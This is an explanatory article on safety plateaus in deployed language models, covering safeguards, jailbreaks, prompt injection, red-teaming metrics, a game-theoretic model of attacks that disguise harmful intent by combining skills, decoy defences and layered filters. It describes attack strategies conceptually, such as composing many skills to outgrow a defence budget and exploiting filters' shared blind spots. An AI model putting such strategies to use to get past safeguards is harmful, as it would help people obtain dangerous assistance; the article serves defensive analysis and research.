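# Safety plateaus in deployed AI systems: does more defensive effort keep making language models safer?

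## What a safety plateau is and how to recognise one

A safety plateau is a period in which a developer puts more effort into a language model's safeguards but gains almost no further safety, while harm is still possible. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harm. Developers add them because a model that can teach chemistry or find faults in software can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such plateaus "frequently observed in real-world deployments", though they cite no case.

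Whether they are right affects where money should go and what the law should allow. If today's safeguards still respond to effort, more of the same work will make models safer. If those safeguards have levelled off but other kinds would work, the money should go to the other kinds. And if no defence can lift safety past a level that still permits serious harm, governments' remaining option is to limit release. Such limits are already being proposed and imposed. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that models' release should be "blocked or reversed" if they miss high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days after that story, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models after learning of a reported way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way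 to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### How developers protect a deployed model

Protection starts in training. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on examples of declining harmful requests and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in its account of industry practice that this refusal training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. An unusual request can therefore still draw out dangerous knowledge.

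Developers therefore add filters, usually smaller AI systems that check what a user sends and what the model writes, and block whatever looks harmful. Anthropic trained one set, its Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of attacks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. To catch more harmful requests, Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

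Other safeguards work on a longer timescale. A developer can monitor accounts for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes staff who investigate such patterns and can then act against the account. Developers also fix weaknesses after someone reports them, and some pay outsiders for the reports. After the June episode, for example, Anthropic retrained a filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Developers usually combine all these measures so that if one fails, another may still work, which is known as defence in depth.

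A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker. Prompt injection is an attack by an outsider, who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, presents developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but stayed relatively high.

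Such figures come from red-teaming, in which people with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may run a fixed list of known attacks or use adaptive attacks, which they adjust to the defence they are testing. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts on which the safeguards fail, or the cost to break, which is the time, money or computing power needed to find a working jailbreak.

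### Four curves that look alike

On a graph of safety against defensive effort, four quite different situations can produce a line that seems to flatten. The invented figures below give the percentage of attacks that the safeguards stop as effort rises from one unit to six.

| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
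| Safety plateau | 50 | 75 | 80 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 92 |
| Hard limit at 80 | 50 | 75 | 79 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 80 |
| Measurement ceiling: true safety | 50 | 75 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| Measurement ceiling: test result | 50 | 75 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort adds less safety than the one before. If S(E) is the safety achieved with effort E, the gain from a fixed extra effort Δ, S(E + Δ) − S(E), shrinks as E grows. Safety still keeps rising, and it may approach complete safety. Almost every kind of investment has diminishing returns eventually, so finding them in safeguards would not be very surprising and would not prove that safety has reached a plateau.

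A safety plateau is a stretch of the curve that is nearly level while a fair share of attacks still gets through. The term covers only that stretch, not what comes after it. In the table, a new kind of safeguard at the sixth unit ends the plateau.

A hard limit is a much stronger claim than a plateau, because it means that no amount of effort, on any kind of defence, will raise safety above a certain level. Someone who saw only units three to five of the table could not tell the two apart. Observation can establish that existing methods have stalled, but establishing a hard limit also requires an argument about defences that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's statement that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks rules out 100% robustness, but it is compatible with steady progress from 99% to 99.9% and beyond.

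With a measurement ceiling, scores level off while safety is still improving, because the test can no longer detect the improvement. For example, on a test of 100 attacks, a system that stops 99.9% of attacks will get a perfect score about nine times in ten, and a system ten times safer can't score any higher.

### Effort, safety and the choice of scale

Anyone who says that safety has plateaued has chosen how to measure effort, how to measure safety, and what scale to plot the result on, often without stating these choices.

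Effort has no natural unit. It can mean money, staff time, training data, computing power or delay to users, and these do not always rise together. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, which clearly increased staff time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter system that needed less than a fortieth of the extra computing power of an earlier design, yet was the most robust of those its developers tested, in over 1,700 hours of human red-teaming. If effort is measured in computing power, robustness improved in that case as effort fell.

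Some defensive effort is wasted. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares add-on defences by the share of unsafe requests that a model still accepts. One defence, which has the model paraphrase the request first, did worse than no defence on most of the models. Another worked best on a DeepSeek model, which accepted 7.5% of unsafe requests, but a Llama model with the same defence accepted 25.6%.

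Time is also a poor proxy for defensive effort, and so is progress in the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would mean that ability accounts for all the differences in resistance). A flat line across successive models is little evidence of a plateau unless we know how much work went into protecting each one.

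Measuring safety requires agreement on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said they had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Whether measured safety has changed therefore depends on whose definition of failure is used. Over-refusal should also be measured separately, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

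The choice of scale matters most and is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 1%, and later to 0.1%. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, regardless of earlier attempts, the expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p.

| Attack success rate | Gain in percentage points | Expected tries to succeed | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
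|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 10% |

Cutting an attack's success rate per try from 10% to 1% removes 9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% removes only 0.9, so progress appears to level off. But each cut multiplies the average number of tries an attacker needs by ten. Against an attacker who stops after 100 independent tries, the second cut helps more. It lowers the chance of at least one success by 54 percentage points, compared with 37 for the first.

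The right scale depends on the harm. Suppose a million casual attempts at some minor harm produce 100,000 harmful answers, and better defences cut that to 10,000 and then to 1,000. Preventing the first 90,000 matters more than preventing the next 9,000, so percentage points are a fair guide. Where one success could be a catastrophe and the attacker is patient, the number of tries needed is a better guide. Even that number somewhat overstates the difficulty of an attack, which is why there is interest in measuring cost to break. Real attackers learn from their failures, software can make a thousand attempts with little effort, and once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, the next harmful answer takes almost no effort.

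Whether returns diminish also depends on how much effort each level in the table takes. If the three levels take one, ten and 100 units of effort, the attacker's expected number of tries rises in proportion to the defender's effort, so returns measured in tries are constant. If they take one, 100 and 10,000 units, returns diminish even when measured in tries.

The UK AI Security Institute's results show how the same evidence can look flat or steep, depending on the scale. Its experts tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. On a yes-or-no scale, nothing had changed, but one attack took 10 minutes of expert time and the other took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Developers have begun to use multiplicative scales themselves. Anthropic has drafted a five-level rating for jailbreak severity in which each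 level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

### Why a curve might go flat

Suppose a curve stays flat on a sensible scale. There are at least five possible reasons, and they predict different things.

Safety may plateau because developers fix the most common and obvious failures first, leaving those that are rare, varied and hard to find. If so, safety should level off even when the attackers stay the same and defensive effort demonstrably rises, and a new kind of safeguard should sharply improve safety again. If successive new kinds of safeguard all levelled off at the same level of safety, there would be a stronger case for a hard limit.

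Attackers may have adapted. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each repair follows a discovery and attackers move on to something else. If this explains the plateau, old attacks should fail increasingly often on new models, while adaptive attacks should keep succeeding at about the same rate. Measured safety should rise after each repair and fall as new techniques spread. Running today's attacks on last year's model would help test this explanation. If they break it far more easily than they break the current one, the safeguards did improve and the attackers kept pace.

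Safety may also level off because a developer chose to stop raising it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early prototype that resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless questions and cost a great deal to run. The company then developed a version that was similarly robust but refused far fewer harmless questions and cost much less to run. A plot of robustness alone would have shown a flat line, because the improvements were in usefulness and price. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a similar later decision to update the biology filter so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests. If choice explains a plateau, safety should rise again once the developer accepts more refusals, cost or delay, and developers with different priorities should level off at different levels of safety.

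Safety may also plateau because defensive effort never rose. A company's safety budget can grow while its spending on safeguards against misuse stays the same or has to cover more models and more kinds of harm. A developer that chooses to stop has a safer setting available and declines to use it, whereas here nobody has done the work to create one. If this is the cause, safety should be flat when plotted against time but still rise when plotted against measured effort, and the areas that received attention should improve more than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute found much stronger defences against biological misuse than against most other kinds, and attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources behind them.

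Finally, the test may be too easy to measure further improvement. If so, scores should cluster near the maximum, and systems that look identical should differ again when red-teamers get a harder test or more time. The effort needed to break a system should also keep rising after the success rate of a standard list of attacks has stopped falling. This explanation is less likely if scores level off well below perfect, although a test can fail in other ways, such as counting harmless answers as harmful.

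## A game model that predicts diminishing returns

Wu and colleagues base their remark about plateaus on a mathematical model of jailbreaking, in which a defender with a limited budget plays against an attacker. In the model, each additional unit of budget increases safety by at most as much as the previous one. This does not imply a plateau, and in simple cases safety keeps rising until no attack succeeds. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026 under the title *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*.

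### The attacker, the defender and the budget

The attacker starts with an intent, such as getting a guide to cheating in online exams. A blunt request would probably fail, so the attacker disguises the intent with one or more skills a language model has learned, such as writing metaphors or playing a role. If each request uses k skills from a set of 30, there are 30 possible disguises when k = 1, 435 when k = 2 and 4,060 when k = 3. The number of combinations is |S^(k)| in the paper and N here.

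Each intent i occurs with probability p(i). When the attacker disguises intent i with combination s, the safeguards catch the attempt with probability a(i,s), the detection accuracy. Detection accuracy reflects the combined effect of refusal training, filters and everything else the developer has in place. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the safeguards miss the attempt and 0 if they catch it.

The defender divides a budget c among all the pairs of intent and combination, putting effort r(i,s) into each. Effort against one combination may also help against others. A transfer matrix T records how much: T(t→s) is the accuracy against combination s that the defender gains from one unit of effort against combination t. The accuracy is then

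a(i,s) = min{1, Σₜ T(t→s) · r(i,t)}.

Suppose the defender puts 0.5 units into catching poems and 0.2 into catching metaphors. Each unit put into metaphors adds 1 to the accuracy against metaphors, and each unit put into poems adds 0.4, so the accuracy against metaphors is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formula caps accuracy at 1 because no defence can catch more than 100% of attempts.

For each intent, the attacker finds the combination with the lowest accuracy and always uses it. Wu and colleagues call this a best-response attacker. They prove that it does at least as well as any attacker who uses one fixed skill or searches for a good one by trial and error, so a defence that holds against it holds against those too. The defender chooses an allocation with this attacker in mind. The equilibrium value J* is the share of attempts that succeed when both sides play as well as they can:

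J* = 1 − max Σᵢ p(i) · minₛ a(i,s),

where the maximum is over all the allocations that the budget allows. At J* = 1 every attack works, and at J* = 0 none does.

### How the attack space outgrows the budget

The paper's Theorem 3.2 gives J* for the case without transfer, in which effort against one combination does nothing for any other. The attacker will go wherever coverage is thinnest, so the defender gains nothing by covering some disguises of an intent better than others and should treat all N alike. Raising the accuracy for one intent by a given amount costs the same whichever intent it is, so the defender does best to spend everything on the most likely one. Each of its combinations then gets c/N, and

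J* = 1 − (c/N) · max p(i).

The table applies this to 30 skills, a budget of 10 and a most likely intent that accounts for 70% of attempts.

| Skills per request (k) | Combinations (N) | J* with a budget of 10 | Budget that keeps J* at 0.767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.767 | 10 |
| 2 | 435 | 0.984 | 145 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.998 | 1,353 |

An attacker who combines three skills instead of one therefore makes the same defensive budget almost useless. Inventing new skills also helps the attacker, since a 31st skill adds one disguise when k = 1 but 435 when k = 3.

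This formula corrects the one in *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025), which presented the first version of the model a year earlier. In that version, the defender split its budget among intents in proportion to their probabilities, and the formula had the sum of the squared probabilities in place of max p(i). With two intents at 0.7 and 0.3, that sum is 0.58 and the maximum is 0.7, so the defender got less from its budget than it could have.

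Wu and colleagues also simulated the game without transfer, using six intents, 30 combinations and a budget of 10. The simulated defender adjusted its allocation over 12,000 steps, and the attacker's success rate settled close to the theorem's value. The researchers then varied the number of combinations from 10 to 80 but kept the budget at 10. The simulations therefore support the algebra about the size of the attack space, but they did not test the effect of a larger budget or involve a language model.

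Theorem 3.2 shows that a fixed budget provides less protection as the attack space grows. This is not a result about diminishing returns, because if the attack space stays the same, J* falls linearly as the budget rises, and each added unit lowers it by the same amount. Wu and colleagues limit the theorem to budgets no larger than N, on the ground that a sensible defender would not use more than necessary. But N units are only enough to cover one intent completely. A defender who worries about several intents has good reason to exceed N, and returns start to fall beyond that point.

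### Why returns to the budget diminish

Proposition B.5, in an appendix that sets out a more realistic version of the game, states that the defender's gains from extra budget diminish. The proof starts with the best allocations for budgets of 10 and 20 units. An equal mixture of the two uses 15 units. Because the constraints on spending and accuracy are linear, the mixture achieves at least the average of their two levels of coverage, and the best allocation for 15 units achieves at least as much as the mixture. Going from 10 to 15 therefore adds at least as much coverage as going from 15 to 20. The same argument applies to any two budgets, so coverage is a concave function of the budget.

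This argument has a gap. The proof adds up coverage over all the pairs of intent and combination using fixed weights, which describe an attacker who keeps using the same mix of disguises however the defence changes. But in the rest of the paper, the attacker always moves to the weakest spot.

The gap is easy to close. A re-optimising attacker gets the highest success rate that any combination offers against a given allocation. Each combination's success rate is a convex function of the defender's effort, meaning that it falls at a slowing or constant rate as effort increases. The highest of several convex functions is also convex, so the averaging argument still works. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) uses the same fact about maxima to prove that a defender's losses are convex in its investment, in a model where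 intruders move through a network step by step. The result would also hold if the attacker could switch intents or change the number of skills, since that only adds options.

However, "diminishing" has a weak sense here. A straight line counts as concave, so the proposition allows returns to stay constant until the defence is complete. Wu and colleagues write that returns diminish "beyond a threshold", but their proof doesn't show that a threshold exists or where it would be.

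### From diminishing returns to a plateau

The diminishing returns in the proposition can be far from a plateau, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two intents, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, ten combinations and no transfer. The defender puts the first ten units into the likelier intent, and each unit lowers J* by 0.7/10 = 0.07. After that intent is fully covered, further units go to the other one, and each lowers J* by 0.03.

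| Budget | J* | Fall in J* from the last unit | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 33 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.03 | no successes |

Returns fall by more than half at the tenth unit, but safety keeps improving until no attack succeeds at 20 units. The last column gives 1/J*, assuming that each attempt starts with a freshly drawn intent. On that scale returns rise, most steeply at the end. The proposition therefore applies to the success rate and need not hold for the attacker's effort.

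Even the drop in returns at ten units depends on who chooses the intent. If the attacker doesn't care which of the two harms they cause, the defender has to cover both equally, and J* falls by 0.05 with each unit from the first to the twentieth. Returns diminish in the table only because the defender can address the more common harm first.

The model can produce something close to a plateau if many different harms are each very rare. For example, one intent might make up 90% of attempts while 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally, again with ten combinations each. The first ten units lower J* from 1 to 0.1. The next ten block one rare intent and lower it only to 0.0999. Full protection takes 10,010 units, and progress would be very slow after the first ten. This is the first explanation of a flat curve given above, that developers fix common failures first. The model takes the probabilities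 as given, so data would be needed to tell whether real misuse follows this pattern.

Directly after the proof, Wu and colleagues say that plateaus are frequent, without citing a source, and offer the proof as a theoretical explanation of them. Elsewhere they cite evidence that jailbreaks persist in leading models, but jailbreaks can persist while safety rises. The paper's support for the claim that plateaus occur is therefore an argument that returns should not increase and an assertion that they have levelled off.

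Because its curve is convex, the model predicts that once gains shrink, they never grow again. If safety stalled and then improved sharply when a developer introduced a new kind of safeguard, that would contradict the model with a fixed transfer matrix.

### What the result depends on

Returns diminish in this model mainly because accuracy has an upper limit. In the two-intent case, they fall once accuracy against the likelier intent reaches 100% and further money has to go elsewhere. Until then, each unit of money raises accuracy by the same amount, so moving from 98% to 99% costs no more than moving from 8% to 9%. In practice, the last errors may be harder to remove, which could also make returns diminish, but the model does not include this effect.

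The assumption about transfer does not rule out "defend once, cover everything" outcomes, although Wu and colleagues say it does. They assume that effort against a combination always gives some protection against that same combination, and that there is an upper bound on the total protection any combination can receive from a unit of effort on each of the others and itself. This bound limits how much protection a combination receives, but not how many combinations a single defence can protect. If effort against one particular disguise worked equally well against all ten, the bound would still hold, yet in the two-intent case the first unit would lower J* by 0.7 and the second would bring it to zero. Proposition B.5 would remain true, but its practical meaning would be very different, because two units would do what previously took 20.

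Concavity doesn't depend on the bound, but it does require that transfer stay the same as the budget grows and that effort be divisible, so that half the money buys at least half the protection. Discovering a more general kind of defence would break the first condition, and a research programme that achieves nothing until it is nearly finished would break the second. Without such conditions, a model can have returns that jump or rise.

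The first half of the protection assumption also rules out deriving a hard limit on safety from the model. If effort against each combination always gives some protection against it, and there are finitely many intents and combinations, then some finite budget stops every attack, though that budget might be absurdly large.

The model restricts transfer in two further ways. First, effort against one intent never helps with another, so a filter that learns to catch disguised questions about explosives gets no better at catching disguised questions about poisons. This may make defence look harder than it is, and it is why the case of 1,000 rare intents takes so much effort. Second, the matrix has no negative entries, which may make defence look easier than it is, because it rules out defences that do harm, like the one in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*.

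The model also assumes a fixed attack space, and relaxing this assumption is the easiest way to get a flat line over time. Suppose the number of combinations doubles every time the defender doubles the budget. Then c/N stays constant, and so does J*, at 0.767 in the one-skill example. Safety plotted against budget would plateau because the attacker keeps up, but cutting the budget would still leave the defender worse off. Some evidence suggests that the list of skills grows slowly. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 32 papers on attacks and found that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of earlier skills, and that training on combinations also helps against unseen attacks. In the model's terms, N may still be large, but a defence can cover much of it at once.

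The payoff doesn't account for legitimate users. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves, for a different game that also scores only malicious requests, that a defender can achieve a perfect score by refusing everything. The budget in Wu and colleagues' game prevents this because they use it to represent training costs, computing power, delay and lost usefulness together. But a developer who could block more attacks and doesn't want to annoy customers then looks the same as one who has run out of money, so the model can't help separate a developer's choice from a technical obstacle. Wu told Smith (2026), in *Player One*, that he wants to study false positives, usefulness, computing costs and transfer between related skills next.

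### How much disguise is worth the trouble

Theorem 3.2 implies that an attacker should mix in as many skills as possible, because J* approaches 1 as the number of combinations grows. In practice, a heavily disguised request may get a heavily disguised answer, which the attacker then has to decode. The appendix accounts for this by multiplying the value of a success by a factor g(k), which starts at 1, never increases, and tends to zero as the number of skills k grows. Proposition B.4 states that the attacker's best number of skills is then finite. The proof is that the attacker's gain cannot exceed g(k) times the value of the intent, so it eventually falls below the gain from some simpler disguise.

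Wu and colleagues conclude that "moderately composed" attacks are the most dangerous and that defenders should concentrate on those. The proposition doesn't establish this, because a finite number can still be large and g(k) may fall arbitrarily slowly. In the earlier example with 30 skills and a budget of 10, if the defender knows k, the best number of skills for the attacker depends on how much each added skill reduces the answer's usefulness. The best number is one if the reduction is a third, two if it is 8%, and three if it is 1%.

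How quickly usefulness falls depends on the model under attack. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and measured their scores on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. These losses are per jailbreak, not per skill, so they don't translate directly into g(k). But they suggest that attackers lose less usefulness to disguise as models improve, which would raise the best k and, with it, the number of combinations a defender has to cover. Longer jailbreaks still reduced performance more than shorter ones, as the proposition assumes.

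### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues' own answer to the growing attack space is deception. The defender picks one combination for each intent and makes it look like a weak spot, for example by accepting the harmful request and returning a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker, who always goes for the weakest spot, concentrates on the decoy, and the defender needs to protect only that. One unit of budget now covers an entire intent. With a whole-number budget c, Theorem 3.4 gives

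J* (misled) = 1 − (the sum of the c largest intent probabilities).

The formula no longer depends on the number of combinations. In the two-intent case, two units instead of 20 are enough to reduce the attacker's success to zero. By Theorem 3.5, the defender never does worse this way than under Theorem 3.2. Returns still diminish because the defender deals with the most likely intents first, but combining more skills no longer helps the attacker.

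All of this assumes that the attacker believes the deception, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. The defender has used the whole budget on the decoys, so every other combination is undefended, and an attacker who tries a few of them will get useful answers. The empty answers that make the decoys look weak do nothing to make the other combinations look defended. If all ten combinations seem equally open and the attacker picks one at random, two units of budget leave J* at 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.86 they achieve without deception.

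Wu and colleagues assigned the simulated attacker to the combinations that the target model already defended best, and its success rate fell by between 40% and 71% across six models. This measures how much a successful deception would help the defender, but the experiments do not show whether attackers would be deceived. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that does try to deceive suspected attackers, giving them vague and misleading replies to use up their time.

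Evidence from network security, where decoys have a longer history, is encouraging but mixed. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system plan decoys for web applications and diverted confirmed attackers to an isolated copy. This reduced break-ins by an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. But *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker recognised openly available decoy systems 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they did not. Attackers can also test code by running it, while a false answer to a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure would be much harder to check. Deception may therefore work best where testing the answer is slow or expensive.

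## Other models: returns that fall, jump or rise

In Wu and colleagues' game, each extra unit of defensive budget adds no more safety than the unit before it. This result follows from how the game represents defence, and other reasonable representations give differently shaped curves of safety against budget. The models below come mostly from software security and military strategy, where researchers were studying contests between attackers and defenders long before language models existed.

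### Finding and fixing faults

Much defensive work consists of finding failures and fixing them. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how quickly this makes a program reliable. They assume that the program starts with N faults, that fault i causes failures at a constant rate of λᵢ per hour of use, and that developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without affecting the others.

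The chance that fault i survives t hours of testing is e^(−λᵢt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λᵢ · e^(−λᵢt). This is small if λᵢ is high, because testers have probably found the fault already. It is also small if λᵢ is low, because the fault hardly ever matters. The contribution is greatest when λᵢ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). No fault can contribute more than that, so for all N faults together

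failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(e·t).

With 100 faults, the bound is 0.037 failures per hour after 1,000 hours of testing and 0.0037 after 10,000. Each halving requires doubling the total testing time, so the next three halvings after 1,000 hours take another 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours. Returns diminish when measured in failures per hour. But the guaranteed average time between failures grows in proportion to testing time, so returns by that measure stay constant.

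This is a worst case, and the actual curve depends on how the failure rates are distributed. The table compares the bound with two invented programs, each with 100 faults. In the first, the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, from one failure in ten hours to one in a million hours. In the second, 50 faults each cause a failure every 100 hours on average, and the other 50 every 10,000 hours.

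| Hours of testing | Bound | Evenly spread faults | Two clusters of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.0045 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 | 0.0043 | 0.0041 |
| 10,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |

With evenly spread faults, the failure rate falls as 1/t, at about a quarter of the bound. With two clusters, testers find nearly all the common faults in the first 1,000 hours but only a tenth of the rare ones. The next 1,000 hours lower the failure rate by only 10%, and this plateau lasts until testing time approaches 10,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that fault rates in real programs form a single hump on a logarithmic scale. If jailbreaks are similar, plateaus between clusters should be uncommon.

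Real developers also break the model's assumptions. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone repairs it, the bound is d times as high. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* says that IBM used to fix faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. New uses can also reduce reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield examined records from a telephone switch whose average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times what the bound guaranteed. That average later fell, apparently because new sites used the switches in new ways. A language model probably becomes less reliable in a similar way when it gains a new feature, such as control of a web browser.

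Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the same idea to attacks on AI systems. They assume that there are N possible attacks, that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given open attack, and that repairs work and last. The probability that at least one attack is still open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 10,000 attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,380 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that all are closed. This bound falls much faster than 1/t because the assumption about ε excludes the very rare faults that slow progress in Bishop and Bloomfield's model.

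How far each repair generalises matters even more. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten equal families, and each round tests one attack at random. If each repair stops only the attack that prompted it, stopping them all takes 7,485 rounds on average. If each repair stops the whole family, the average is 29 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also show that if new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because models accept longer conversations, developers may eventually stop each attack but never reach a point when all possible attacks are stopped.

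### Attackers who search the same system

An attacker looking for a way in does much the same work as a tester. Anderson argues that, over a wide range of testing times t, the failure rate is roughly equal to K/t, rather than just below some multiple of 1/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. In his example, faults become five times harder for everybody to find. Attackers then need five times as long to find a given fault, but defenders have removed fewer faults, and the two effects cancel. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that speeds up both sides' searches equally makes no difference in the long run. It could still matter a great deal in the short run if attackers get it first or developers are slow to make repairs.

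Anderson also describes how this process can stall. Vendors keep adding code, and the new faults may offset the gains from fixing old ones. Reliability then stays level even though the repairs work, and it would fall if vendors stopped making them.

An earlier paper, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, gives a bleaker example for defenders. A program has a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours a year finds roughly 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's fault. Anderson puts that chance at 10%, but his own figures imply 1%, since ten million hours is a hundredth of a billion. The defender's work makes the attacker's search only 1% slower.

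On any reasonable scale, that is a plateau. It doesn't contradict the 1/t bound, which only limits the failure rate once testing time approaches a billion hours. Anderson mentions that developers can escape the plateau by making the critical part of the system small enough to search completely, or by finding one fix for a large class of faults, as a new compiler might do for a common type of memory error. If half the faults belonged to that class, the fix would immediately halve a failure rate that had hardly moved for years.

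### Layers of filters

With defence in depth, a harmful request has to get past every safeguard. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, two filters miss 1%, three miss 0.1% and four miss 0.01%. Each filter multiplies the average number of tries an attacker needs to succeed by ten, so each adds more tries than the one before it.

Filters that developers train on similar examples are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that a share b of attacks gets past every filter, and that each filter independently misses a share m of the rest. Then n filters miss

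b + (1 − b) · mⁿ.

The table uses b = 2% and m = 10%.

| Filters | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared blind spot | Average tries per success with the blind spot | Share of attacks reaching the last filter that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 8 | 12% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% | 34 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 48 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 50 | 96% |

This is a true plateau, flat whether measured in percentage points or in tries. Adding more filters of the same kind would never bring the misses below 2%. But a different kind of safeguard, such as account monitoring, might catch half of what every filter misses, bringing the total down to 1%.

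Testing the filters one at a time would not reveal the problem. A developer who measured a miss rate of 11.8% for each of the four filters and multiplied the rates together would expect total misses of about 0.02%, which is a hundred times too low. The last column is a better warning sign, because it would stay the same from row to row if the filters were independent, but climbs towards 100% when they share a blind spot.

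Extra filters also block more harmless requests. If each filter independently blocks 1% of them, four block 3.9%. The fourth filter adds about one percentage point of over-refusal and stops less than a tenth of a percentage point of attacks. Most developers would leave it out, and an outsider could easily mistake the resulting plateau for a lack of effort.

The 2% figure also assumes that attackers choose their methods without knowing which will work. An attacker who discovers the filters' shared blind spot can get past them every time. Anderson describes a similar problem with the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed and the technology became largely ineffective.

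### When defence provokes attack

None of the models so far lets attackers work harder in response to a better defence. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, puts this response at the centre of a model of AI in cybersecurity. The attacker's investment in AI, a, makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's tools less effective, for example by helping malicious software evade detection. The defender's investment is d, and the probability of a breach is

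q = q₀·h(a) / [q₀·h(a) + (1 − q₀)·(1 + δ(a)·d·s)].

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests. The function h(a) is the strength of attacks, which starts at 1 and rises with a. The function δ(a) is the effectiveness of each unit of defence, which falls as a rises, and s reflects how much information the defender's systems have. The variables a and d measure how intensively the attacker and defender use AI, not how much they spend, so a curve plotted against money could look different.

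Bono's arms race ratio, R, compares the two sides' next units of investment. It is the amount by which an extra unit of attack raises q, divided by the amount by which an extra unit of defence lowers it:

R = h′(a)·(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / [h(a)·δ(a)·s] + |δ′(a)|·d / δ(a).

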